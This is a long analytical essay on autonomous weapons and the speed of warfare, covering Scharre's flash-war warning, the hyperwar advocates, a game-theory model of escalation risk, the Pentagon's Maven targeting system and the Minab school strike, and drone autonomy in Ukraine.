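A flash war could begin even if every weapon worked as its designers intended, because it would result from how two sides' weapons reacted to each other, which neither side could fully test in advance. By contrast, when a Patriot battery mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, the fault is inside the battery, where engineers can look for it.

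The best-known version of this warning comes from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the original Directive 3000.09 and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He set it out in 2018 in the Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* and the book *Army of None*. Scharre accepted the industry's main premise, that autonomy allows faster reactions, which are an advantage in battle. He also mentioned Chinese military scholars who expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to make the decisions. But he worried about both sides having such machines at once, and his main evidence came from the stock market.

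### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell in milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The faster selling pushed the price down further, and other buyers pulled out. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points for the day, and most of that fall happened within minutes.

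Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and the price began to recover. Some individual stocks kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, a few at a penny a share. Regulators later extended circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too quickly, to individual stocks.

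Blaming the crash on trading algorithms is a slight simplification, because investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day and economists still disagree about how much the fund's sale mattered. But the crash is a good example of what Scharre fears. Each program followed a rule that looked sensible to its owner, and together they produced a result none of the owners wanted, before anyone could work out what was happening.

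### From trading to shooting

Trading firms don't show their algorithms to competitors, and militaries are even less likely to show theirs to an enemy. Rival forces would therefore learn how their weapons interact only when the weapons met. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, the transcript of a talk about the book, Scharre added that "there is no referee to call time-out in war," so nobody outside the conflict could stop the interaction.

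The talk illustrates the risk with a small incident in which Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea. The United States protested, and China returned the drone, blaming a low-ranking person who had acted without permission. If the Americans had programmed their drone to shoot at anything that grabbed it, and a Chinese robot with orders to return fire had grabbed it, two reasonable rules of self-defense would have produced a gunfight that no one ordered. Each government would then have had to guess whether the other meant it.

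People handle such situations partly because they can follow vague orders. In a later interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Scharre gave the example of an order to defend yourself without starting a war. A ship's captain will roughly understand it. Scharre said an AI system might too, but he doubted that it would do so reliably in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

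Scharre also put a limit on the warning that people who repeat it often leave out. He told the Carnegie audience that a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible", because ships and aircraft take time to move and people could begin to react. He was more worried about cyberspace. A country's defensive software might respond to an intrusion by disabling the computer it came from, and a rival's software might do the same. If each response took a tenth of a second, the two programs could exchange 600 in a minute, and some of the disabled computers might run ports or power stations.

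So the objection applies least to the drones and missiles that most defense startups sell, but it still applies. If a base automatically shells the source of any rocket fire, and the enemy's base does the same, the exchange could grow for several minutes before a senior officer understands it. A person could in principle intervene in that time, but only if they knew what to stop.

A military can also build a partial substitute for the referee by itself. Directive 3000.09 already holds autonomous weapons to their commander's limits on time and area, which works like a circuit breaker on one side only. If a group of drones stops attacking after ten minutes unless a commander renews the order, it can't carry on a war that nobody wants, but an enemy without such a limit keeps shooting after the drones stop. A pause like that would be absurd for a laser defending a base, but it might be well worth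 the lost time for drones hunting missile launchers inside a nuclear-armed country.

### Where the two arguments part

The warning and the industry's argument share their first two premises.

| Scharre's warning | The industry's argument |
|---|---|
| Machines can find and attack targets faster than people can. | Machines can find and attack targets faster than people can. |
| Rivalry will push each side to remove people in order to keep up. | Rivals will remove people, whatever the United States does. |
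| *They part here.* Fast weapons on both sides can set each other off in ways nobody intended. | *They part here.* The slower side loses, and its weakness may invite an attack. |
| War has no circuit breaker. | A rival that expects to lose will not attack. |
| Governments should keep people able to stop the fighting, and seek limits that rivals share. | The United States should build fast weapons first. |

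Scharre describes the competitive pressure as strongly as any executive. He often quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. An advocate of speed would answer that the United States should field such weapons first, whereas Scharre sees a trap in which militaries give up control they would all prefer to keep.

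The industry's argument and Scharre's differ on how a country's own speed affects the danger. In the industry's argument, the danger comes from the enemy, so a faster American force always reduces it. In Scharre's, it comes from the interaction between both sides' machines, so a faster American force may make defeat less likely but an accidental war more likely. Both effects could be real, in which case the argument depends on how large each one is.

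### Hyperwar in 2017

The optimistic version appeared more than a year before Scharre's essay, in "On Hyperwar" (U.S. Naval Institute, 2017), by John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of an AI company called SparkCognition. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of smaller decisions without further approval. Allen and Husain expected this to give "the decisive edge" to the more autonomous side, and they urged the United States to invest to prepare for it. A note at the end disclosed that Allen sat on SparkCognition's board.

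Most of their case rests on two short stories. In the first, a swarm of autonomous weapons cripples an American destroyer whose crew can't react in time. In the second, set in 2027, the ship has AI defenses. Its software detects an intrusion into the ship's computers, predicts within a second that a bigger attack will follow, and warns the rest of the fleet. The captain releases a swarm of interceptors with a wave of the hand, and the ship survives. Afterward the captain reflects that the steps requiring human decisions "nearly risked the ship".

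The software in the story happens to be right, but most intrusions into military computers are not the start of a war. If this one had been a spy agency stealing files, the software would have put a fleet on alert needlessly, and a rival's software might have detected the alert and responded in kind. Allen and Husain called for "a searching conversation" about the moral side of hyperwar, but they did not discuss accidental escalation. They also never say in the story who attacked the ship or whether any government had decided to.

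The idea spread quickly through the defense press. C4ISRNET followed the article with an interview with Husain, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), and he was still promoting hyperwar in a 2021 article for NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher. Academic critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* predicted an arms race that would make crises less stable, though it acknowledged that automatic defenses against missiles and mortar shells had long existed. Scharre credits Allen and Husain with the word "hyperwar" but uses it for the future he wants to avoid. The two arguments have therefore coexisted since at least 2017, but since 2022 the optimistic one has gained much more money and the support of the Pentagon's leaders.

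### Karp's essay and Palantir's manifesto

In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) answered people who wanted to pause the development of advanced AI. He granted that their concerns were "not unjustified" and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software "necessarily brings risks", but he thought a halt would be a mistake because America's adversaries would carry on. "This is an arms race of a different kind," he wrote, "and it has begun." He argued that any hesitation by the United States would "be punished" and that lasting peace often comes only from a credible threat of war. Karp disclosed that Palantir had a stake in the debate.

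The essay ends with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which urged quick action on an atomic bomb. This history supports Karp's argument less than it seems to, because the American project began as a race against Germany, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Einstein's advice was reasonable, since he could not have known that, but the example shows that a country can be quite wrong about how fast its rival is moving.

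Karp also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on how the power to hurt gives a country bargaining power. The quotation comes from *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a later chapter of that book, on mutual alarm, Schelling argued that an advantage for whoever acts first is one of the most dangerous features military forces can have, because each side may attack out of fear that the other is about to. Karp leaves out this argument, which is close to Scharre's objection. Karp's proposed guardrails on how AI programs connect themselves to defense networks might reduce the risk of a flash war, but he offers them to keep machines under their makers' control and never mentions two sides' machines provoking each other.

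Karp has since repeated the argument. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the United States would "very likely" fight China, Russia and Iran at once, and that the Pentagon should therefore keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto based on a book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. It drew 32 million views (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). In it, Palantir argues that the atomic age is ending and that AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence, and repeats the 2023 line that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".

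Nuclear deterrence came with safeguards, many of which governments added after near misses. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from provoking each other. An era of deterrence built on AI would presumably need its own safeguards, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the manifesto includes none.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

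Hegseth's AI strategy for the Department of War made a similar ranking of risks official. The passage headed "Speed wins" is mostly about how quickly the department adopts AI, but it also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which in AI usually means how reliably a system does what people intend. A force whose software is unreliable in that sense is more likely to act unexpectedly in a standoff.

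The strategy backs up this ranking by ordering the Pentagon to field the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". On its face, the waiver power could reach parts of Directive 3000.09, which is policy, not law, although nothing public shows that the board has used it that way.

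The ranking is sensible for much of what the memo covers. If a chatbot that drafts supply reports makes a mistake, someone corrects it, so waiting two years for a perfect one would be silly. But the ranking also applies to Agent Network, a project to use AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". In a standoff between nuclear powers, weighing risks as if the war had already started is close to the opposite of what a government should do.

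The strategy does not discuss escalation, but one stated purpose of Directive 3000.09 is to reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Both documents were in force through 2026, and the White House's June memorandum again called for rigorous testing, so official policy is not uniform. One of the strategy's projects, a simulation program called Ender's Foundry, could be used to study how opposing autonomous forces trigger responses from each other, though its stated aim is to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI.

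### A game with two players

A simple game helps show what each side is assuming. Two rival countries each choose between a fast force, which responds without human approval, and a slow one, which waits for it. The payoffs are invented units of benefit.

| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| You are slow | 3 for each | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You are fast | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 − *pL* for each |

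Here *p* is the chance that two fast forces set off a runaway escalation, and *L* is the loss each country would suffer if they did. Setting *L* at 100 makes that loss 25 times the largest possible gain.

If *p* is 1 percent, two fast countries get 2 − 1 = 1 each. A country does better by being fast whether its rival is slow (4 instead of 3) or fast (1 instead of 0). Both therefore choose to be fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Scharre's description of an arms race in speed.

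If *p* is 3 percent, two fast countries get 2 − 3 = −1 each. A country facing a fast rival then does better by staying slow and getting 0, so being fast is no longer the dominant strategy. The switch happens at 2 percent, where *pL* equals 2.

The higher risk doesn't make both countries stay slow, because being fast against a slow rival still yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The game has become chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The best move in chicken is to commit first and make sure the other driver sees it. So a greater danger of flash war can strengthen the argument for going first, provided that the rival notices and backs down. If both countries commit to being fast, each ends up with −1.

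The game assumes that the countries are identical, choose once and simultaneously, know *p* and *L*, and care only about average results. It also assumes that they can't make an enforceable agreement and that each must be entirely fast or entirely slow, whereas a real force can automate its missile defense and still require human approval before bombing anything.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that runaway escalation happens only when both sides are fast. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles because it had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't trust the new system and thought five missiles made no sense as a first strike, so he reported a malfunction. An automated response could have started a war without any fast system on the American side. If a fast force facing a slow rival had even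 a 2 percent chance of starting a war this way, being fast would be worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from staying slow. Each country would then do best to stay slow if it trusted its rival to do the same. If it expected a fast rival, it would still do better to be fast, because the war would hurt the slow country too. With *p* at 3 percent, staying slow would be worth 0 − 2 = −2, and being fast −1.

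The second is the 0 that a slow country gets against a fast one, which assumes that requiring human approval leads to something like defeat. Suppose instead that a country that automates its defenses but requires human approval for attacks would get 1.5. Being fast would then no longer be dominant, even with *p* at 1 percent, because 1 is less than 1.5. This is why it matters whether most fights are decided in seconds or only some.

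Nobody knows the value of *p*. No flash war has ever happened, which is consistent with either 1 percent or 3 percent. The period the figure covers also matters, since a 1 percent chance in each crisis becomes about 18 percent over twenty crises. An advocate who never mentions escalation is in effect setting *p* to zero. Even at zero, two fast countries get only 2 each, so both would still do better under a limit that both kept.

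### Does autonomy deter?

The industry's main reply is that fast weapons keep wars from starting, so the escalation never begins. Karp put it crudely to the New York Times, as quoted in Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*: "You scare the crap out of your adversaries." This is a serious argument, because China's leaders would be less likely to send an invasion fleet to Taiwan if they believed that thousands of American drones would sink it.

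Drones deter an enemy by being effective and numerous, and they would deter nearly as well if a person approved each attack. Removing the person strengthens deterrence only when the enemy doubts that the person would approve the attack. In theory, an automatic weapon then makes the threat more believable because there is no one to back down.

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes an imaginary version of the Cuban missile crisis devised by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry autonomous weapons that will fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If the Soviets believe this, the decision to start a war is entirely theirs, and they will probably turn back. But from the deck of a Soviet freighter, a ship that fires automatically looks just like one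 with a sailor at the trigger, so Moscow might well suspect a bluff.

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the blockade without boarding it, partly to give Khrushchev more time. An automatic weapon would have taken that choice away, unless someone had programmed an exception for tankers.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". A government could prove it by showing the enemy its code, but this might expose a weakness. The government also has good reason to lie, because a believed bluff brings the benefit of automation without the risk. Companies' fast software updates make the problem worse, because a navy that can change its ships' software every week can always restore human control.

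In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would launch the attack automatically, and others read that people controlled the launch. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians did not find it more believable on average, but their support for backing down was nine points higher when the threat was automated.

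These effects are modest, and participants were simply told that the automated system existed, when convincing an adversary of this is the hardest part. The experiment also concerned nuclear weapons, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress that automating drones is far less dangerous. Still, the results suggest that automation can make a threat more effective. They support Karp's argument only in part, because the threat in the survey helped an invader. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries never to automate their own nuclear launches.

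Speed can also calm a crisis without relying on threats. Horowitz points out that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think, and that leaders like to keep control of escalation and so have reason not to hand it to machines. In 1983, Petrov would have benefited from a faster and better sensor, but a faster response would have been dangerous, so it is possible to want faster detection without wanting faster response.

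Whether fast conventional weapons are stabilizing probably depends on how safe the other side feels. Horowitz expects a country to take fewer risks with automation if it is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A country that fears losing a conventional war within hours may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or let lower-ranking officers launch them. As Horowitz said in NTI's *Risky Business*, fighting at machine speed can hasten either victory or defeat. Scharre thinks China's current nuclear buildup is partly a reaction to American drones, satellites and other technology. If so, the premise that rivals will proceed whatever the United States does is only partly true, because American choices affect what they build.

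### Do advocates answer the objection?

Advocates mostly leave out the warning about flash war. Karp, Allen and Husain, and the Pentagon's strategy all acknowledge that AI carries some risk, but they mean machines that behave badly or a public that worries too much. Emil Michael came closest to an answer when he called automatic missile defense in space low-risk because it only hits things that are already attacking. That is a good answer for missile defense, since destroying a warhead gives the enemy nothing to avenge and so doesn't feed a cycle of escalation, but it doesn't address automatic counterattacks.

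Advocates could say much more, and Scharre has made many of the points they could use. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that there "aren't really historical examples of accidental wars". He expects a missile exchange to take hours and even a lightning invasion to take days, because AI won't change how fast missiles fly or tanks drive. He thinks autonomous weapons are fine for some uses. He put something like hyperwar perhaps 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace, where he expects it much sooner.

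This reply weakens the advocates' own premise. If physical war stays slow enough for people to stop it, it is also slow enough for people to approve many of the decisions in it. Advocates can partly answer this objection, because stopping a war takes one decision and approving every shot takes thousands, so a commander on the loop might manage the first but not the second. But that answer supports supervised autonomy with a reliable way to call a halt, and few advocates describe how that halt would work.

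Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but admitted, "I don't know how you do that in practice". It is harder for inspectors to check whether a drone's software waits for permission than to count missile silos, and a limit that nobody can check mainly restrains the countries that would have behaved well anyway. His first choice is a narrower agreement among all the nuclear powers that people will control any use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on that for their two countries in 2024. For conventional forces, Horowitz suggests that countries tell each other about autonomous systems in the field, so that an accident is recognized as one. His proposal is modeled on the 1972 naval agreement, and he thinks it would work best in peacetime.

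Scharre's estimate of 30 or 40 years also deserves some suspicion. He said in the same interview that AI keeps surprising him, and that things he had expected by about 2040 were already happening. He thinks the main obstacle is how slowly militaries adopt what already exists. In 2018 an audience member at Carnegie asked whether there would be time to make any moral choices about these weapons. Scharre replied that the slowness of the Pentagon's buying process was "going to buy you time". The startups and the Pentagon are now trying to speed up that process.

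## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show about the speed of combat

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 gave advocates of speed their best example so far. A month into it, Sankar told Bloomberg TV that people would remember it as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI. The remark, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), makes two claims at once. Software can make a campaign more productive without driving it, much as spreadsheets make a bank more productive. Sankar attached no measurement to either claim in the quoted remarks, and Palantir sells the software. "First" is doubtful too, since the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that Israel had used a program called Lavender to pick out thousands of suspected militants for bombing in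 Gaza. (Israel's military disputed the account and said analysts checked each target.)

In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that two data systems, one of them Palantir's Maven, had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). In the same statement, he said the technology had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East "from weeks to hours".

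Those can't be the same measurement, because going from two days to ten seconds makes a process about 17,000 times as fast, while going from two weeks to four hours makes it 84 times as fast. Stanley didn't define when either measurement starts or stops. My best reading is that "seconds" covers one software step, such as suggesting a weapon for a target that someone has already picked, and "hours" covers a whole headquarters agreeing on what to strike. If so, the second figure, which is still impressive, is the better guide to how fast the military worked.

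Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that even the lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon did not know how AI was being used, although one Republican on the committee, Rob Wittman, was confident that a human was in the loop for strikes. Senator Mark Kelly asked officials directly how much human involvement there was before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*.

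### What Maven does

Maven was meant at first to spare analysts from watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. Stanley's account of what happened next is more interesting than the headline numbers. The image-recognition models worked, but they didn't help much while analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and paste the results into PowerPoint. The bigger gain came from putting everything in one system, which more than 50,000 people now use. In outline, a strike passes through it like this:

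1. Satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports feed data into Maven.
2. Image-recognition models mark objects that might be of military interest, such as a launcher or a radar.
3. Maven shows these on a shared map alongside other intelligence about the same place.
4. An officer decides that one of them should be a target and adds it to a list, which the software helps to rank.
5. Staff check the intelligence, the danger to civilians and the legal position, while the software suggests which aircraft or missile could hit the target.
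6. A commander approves the strike, and the order goes to a unit.
7. Analysts examine new images to see what the strike destroyed.

People make the decisions at the fourth, fifth and sixth steps. In March, Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, which helped staff work through large volumes of intelligence reports, according to The Independent. The newspaper's source said that people still chose the targets. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. Officially, Maven only supports it, but in practice the difference depends on whether the people at those three steps have the time and reason to disagree with the software.

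Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. The models have surely improved a great deal since then. But the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published comparable figures from Iran, so outsiders can't say what Maven's error rate was there.

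### How long people had to review each target

The pace of the campaign gives a rough idea of how much time people had. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven, according to Just Security. War on the Rocks gives a Pentagon figure of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day, and a claim by the Maven program that it has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. If approvers work around the clock, the time available for each target is:

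| Targets per day | One approver on duty | Ten on duty, working in parallel | Approvers on duty needed to spend an hour on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (the campaign's average) | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes | 15 |
| 1,000 (the first day) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 (the Maven program's claim) | 17 seconds | Just under 3 minutes | 209 |

The last column matters most. Keeping 42 approvers on duty takes perhaps a hundred on the payroll, allowing for sleep, which is few for a military that was spending billions of dollars on the war. So a government that gives each target 86 seconds has chosen to do so, even if it didn't think of it as a choice. The public figures don't include how many people approved targets in Iran, and without that number we can infer very little from a strike count about how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

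The table probably exaggerates the rush on the first day. Most targets on the opening day of an air war are buildings, runways and radars that planners listed weeks or years earlier, so staff can review them long before the war starts. When a target turns up during the fighting, someone has to review it the same day.

Strike counts are also weak evidence that AI sped anything up. The Air Force counted nearly 20,000 aim points struck in about a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, without Maven. The comparison is rough, because one target can have several aim points and American ground troops found many of the targets in 2003. Still, the American military could strike many targets quickly before it had this software.

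Maven seems to affect the number of people needed for targeting most. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps thought about 20 people with Maven could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 in 2003. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, which would give 20 people dividing the work 72 seconds for each decision. The saving in labor is real if the software takes over only the searching and copying, but if some of the other 1,980 people also caught mistakes, the smaller team would not fully replace the larger one.

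Militaries also don't always use the time they have to review targets. Abraham's sources said that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, mainly to check that the target was a man. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defense and a waiver for commanders. That minimum might stop an operator from approving shots by reflex, but it would offer almost no protection when someone is approving a target list, because one person could lawfully approve a thousand targets in 83 minutes.

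### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In *Pentagon Report*, Turse (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 and reported an early military finding that an American "targeting error" was responsible.

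The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. By the summer it had interviewed service members but released no results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings were still unpublished in late October, and most of what is known about them comes from officials who talked to Bloomberg for a September story. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, gives this sequence of events. Years earlier, intelligence staff had recorded the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Seven years later, some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, expected Maven to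 flag old or contradictory information about a target. It evidently didn't, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site.

Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. The contract may well say this, but the staff who relied on Maven to catch such faults either didn't know it or had forgotten. This misunderstanding is dangerous because Maven processes a thousand targets a day.

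*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes further in its headline than the findings it describes. Investigators listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, including cuts to the office that worked on protecting civilians. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike, because a human had already approved it.

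I think speed explains at most part of why these children were killed, and not in the way advocates or critics usually describe. Nothing about the enemy forced anyone to decide within 86 seconds, and the warning sign had been visible for about eight years. Commanders also bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, according to reporting cited by Just Security. There is a decent military reason to hit many targets on the first day, before the enemy can hide what is movable, but it doesn't apply to a school, which would have been in the same place on the second day.

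The case doesn't show that militaries should keep software out of targeting, either. The military used its software to produce targets faster, but could also have used it to check them. Comparing a new satellite image with an old database entry is tedious work that a computer can do in seconds for every target on the list, and a program that processed the 2019 note might have stopped the strike.

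On September 16, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of the coverage, describes the main worry as whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The Minab strike suggests that information can matter more than time, because an approver with a full hour and the wrong database would probably have approved it too.

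The hearing appears to be the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or a company, so nobody was there to defend Maven. One witness came from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In a submission to UN talks that June, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer despite one's own doubts. It also predicted that protection for civilians would gradually weaken as states accepted statistical outputs in place of legal judgment. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch bad data are a fairly good example of automation bias. One disaster can't establish that protection for civilians is weakening, because that would require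 error rates over time, which the Pentagon doesn't release.

### How autonomous are the drones in Ukraine?

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the school strike in Minab. Ukraine's small attack drones differ from a Tomahawk flying to stored coordinates, because their pilots usually watch live video of the target until the last moments and would see a playground.

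People still fly most of these drones, over a radio link or a fiber-optic cable. The most common use of AI is terminal guidance. The pilot locks the software onto a target, such as a truck, and the drone steers itself for the last several hundred meters, where jamming is often worst and hills block the signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. Those figures came from people in Ukraine's drone effort and surely vary with the weather, the pilot and the target, but even half that gain would be a good reason to buy the software.

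One reason to automate a drone's final approach has little to do with speed: the pilot's video link often breaks. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, which is plenty of time for a pilot whose link is working. Brandon Tseng's best-known claim about Ukraine also concerns jamming. According to The Cipher Brief, he said that Shield AI's V-BAT drone had flown a targeting mission there while the Russians were jamming GPS and radio. This is a company's account of its own product and covers only one mission, but Shield AI would have had trouble hiding the loss of the drone from the Ukrainians, who are demanding customers.

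Some weapons find and attack people without a pilot. The House commission's record includes an August 2026 New York Times story headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." Judging by the headline, such a killing was still unusual enough to be news four and a half years into the war. Steckler, who interviewed members of Ukraine's armed forces, describes the cheap drones there as semi-autonomous. This could change quickly, because guidance software that follows a truck can be extended to search for trucks.

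### Weeks for a jammer, months for a cable

The companies' best-supported claim about Ukraine is that militaries must adapt faster. About 70 percent of the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells that the United States sent Ukraine hit their targets at first. Six weeks later only 6 percent did, because Russia had learned to jam them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress those figures in 2024 and estimated that a new weapon performs at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Excalibur took more than a decade to develop. No procurement reform could have produced a new shell in six weeks, though a software fix might have been possible in that time.

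New hardware takes longer to field. Russia's fiber-optic drones appeared in the spring of 2024. Ukraine understood the idea immediately but was still working to produce its own in large numbers a year later, because it needed factories, cable and trained pilots.

Politicians have made stronger claims. In May 2026, an opening statement at a subcommittee hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described Ukraine's timeline from innovation to battlefield use as having gone "from months to minutes". A soldier can change a drone's radio frequency in minutes, but nobody invents, builds and delivers a weapon that fast, and the statement as transcribed gives no example. The exaggeration is unnecessary, because even a timeline of weeks is much faster than the Pentagon's.

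### Why faster targeting hasn't moved the front

Ukraine had fast targeting software from the start. In 2022 press reports credited GIS Arta, an app that passes a target's location to the nearest suitable gun, with cutting the time between spotting a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one minute. Karp later said that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. He didn't define "most" or "targeting", and neither government publishes data that could test the claim. In *The Datafication of War*, a critical briefing from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Croft (2025) notes that national security exemptions usually shield the details of Palantir's work with governments. Even if Karp was right, the front still barely moved.

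In 2024 Russia captured roughly 4,200 square kilometers, about 0.7 percent of Ukraine. Its troops took the town of Avdiivka that February but did not take most of Pokrovsk, some 40 kilometers away, until the end of 2025, an average advance of about 60 meters a day.

Individual strikes got much faster, and that is one reason the war as a whole got slower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that quick kill chains produce quick wars. If drones watch everything within 15 or 20 kilometers of the front and can hit a vehicle minutes after spotting it, nobody can gather fifty tanks for a breakthrough. Attackers advance slowly in groups of two or three, often on foot, and bring up food and ammunition in small loads. This hurts the attacker more, because the attacker has to move while a defender can stay in a cellar.

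Minefields, shortages of infantry and Ukraine's limited supply of shells also mattered, and the front can still move where there are few defenders. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops made a surprise attack across a thinly held stretch of the border, and within a week Ukraine claimed to control about 1,000 square kilometers of Russia's Kursk region.

The war in Iran tests a reply an advocate could make, that Ukraine is slow only because both sides are fast and that a side with a big lead in targeting would win quickly. American forces had overwhelming superiority and hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but did not bring strategic success or make America fight in a fundamentally different way. A government can take months to decide whether to give in, even if it loses a thousand buildings in a day.

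### Lindsay's argument after two wars

In 2023 Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, offered a theory of why war at machine speed always seems to be ten years away. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* starts from the economic idea that AI makes prediction cheap. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether the shape in a photograph is a truck. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgment about which outcomes are worth having. For example, a weather model can give you the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

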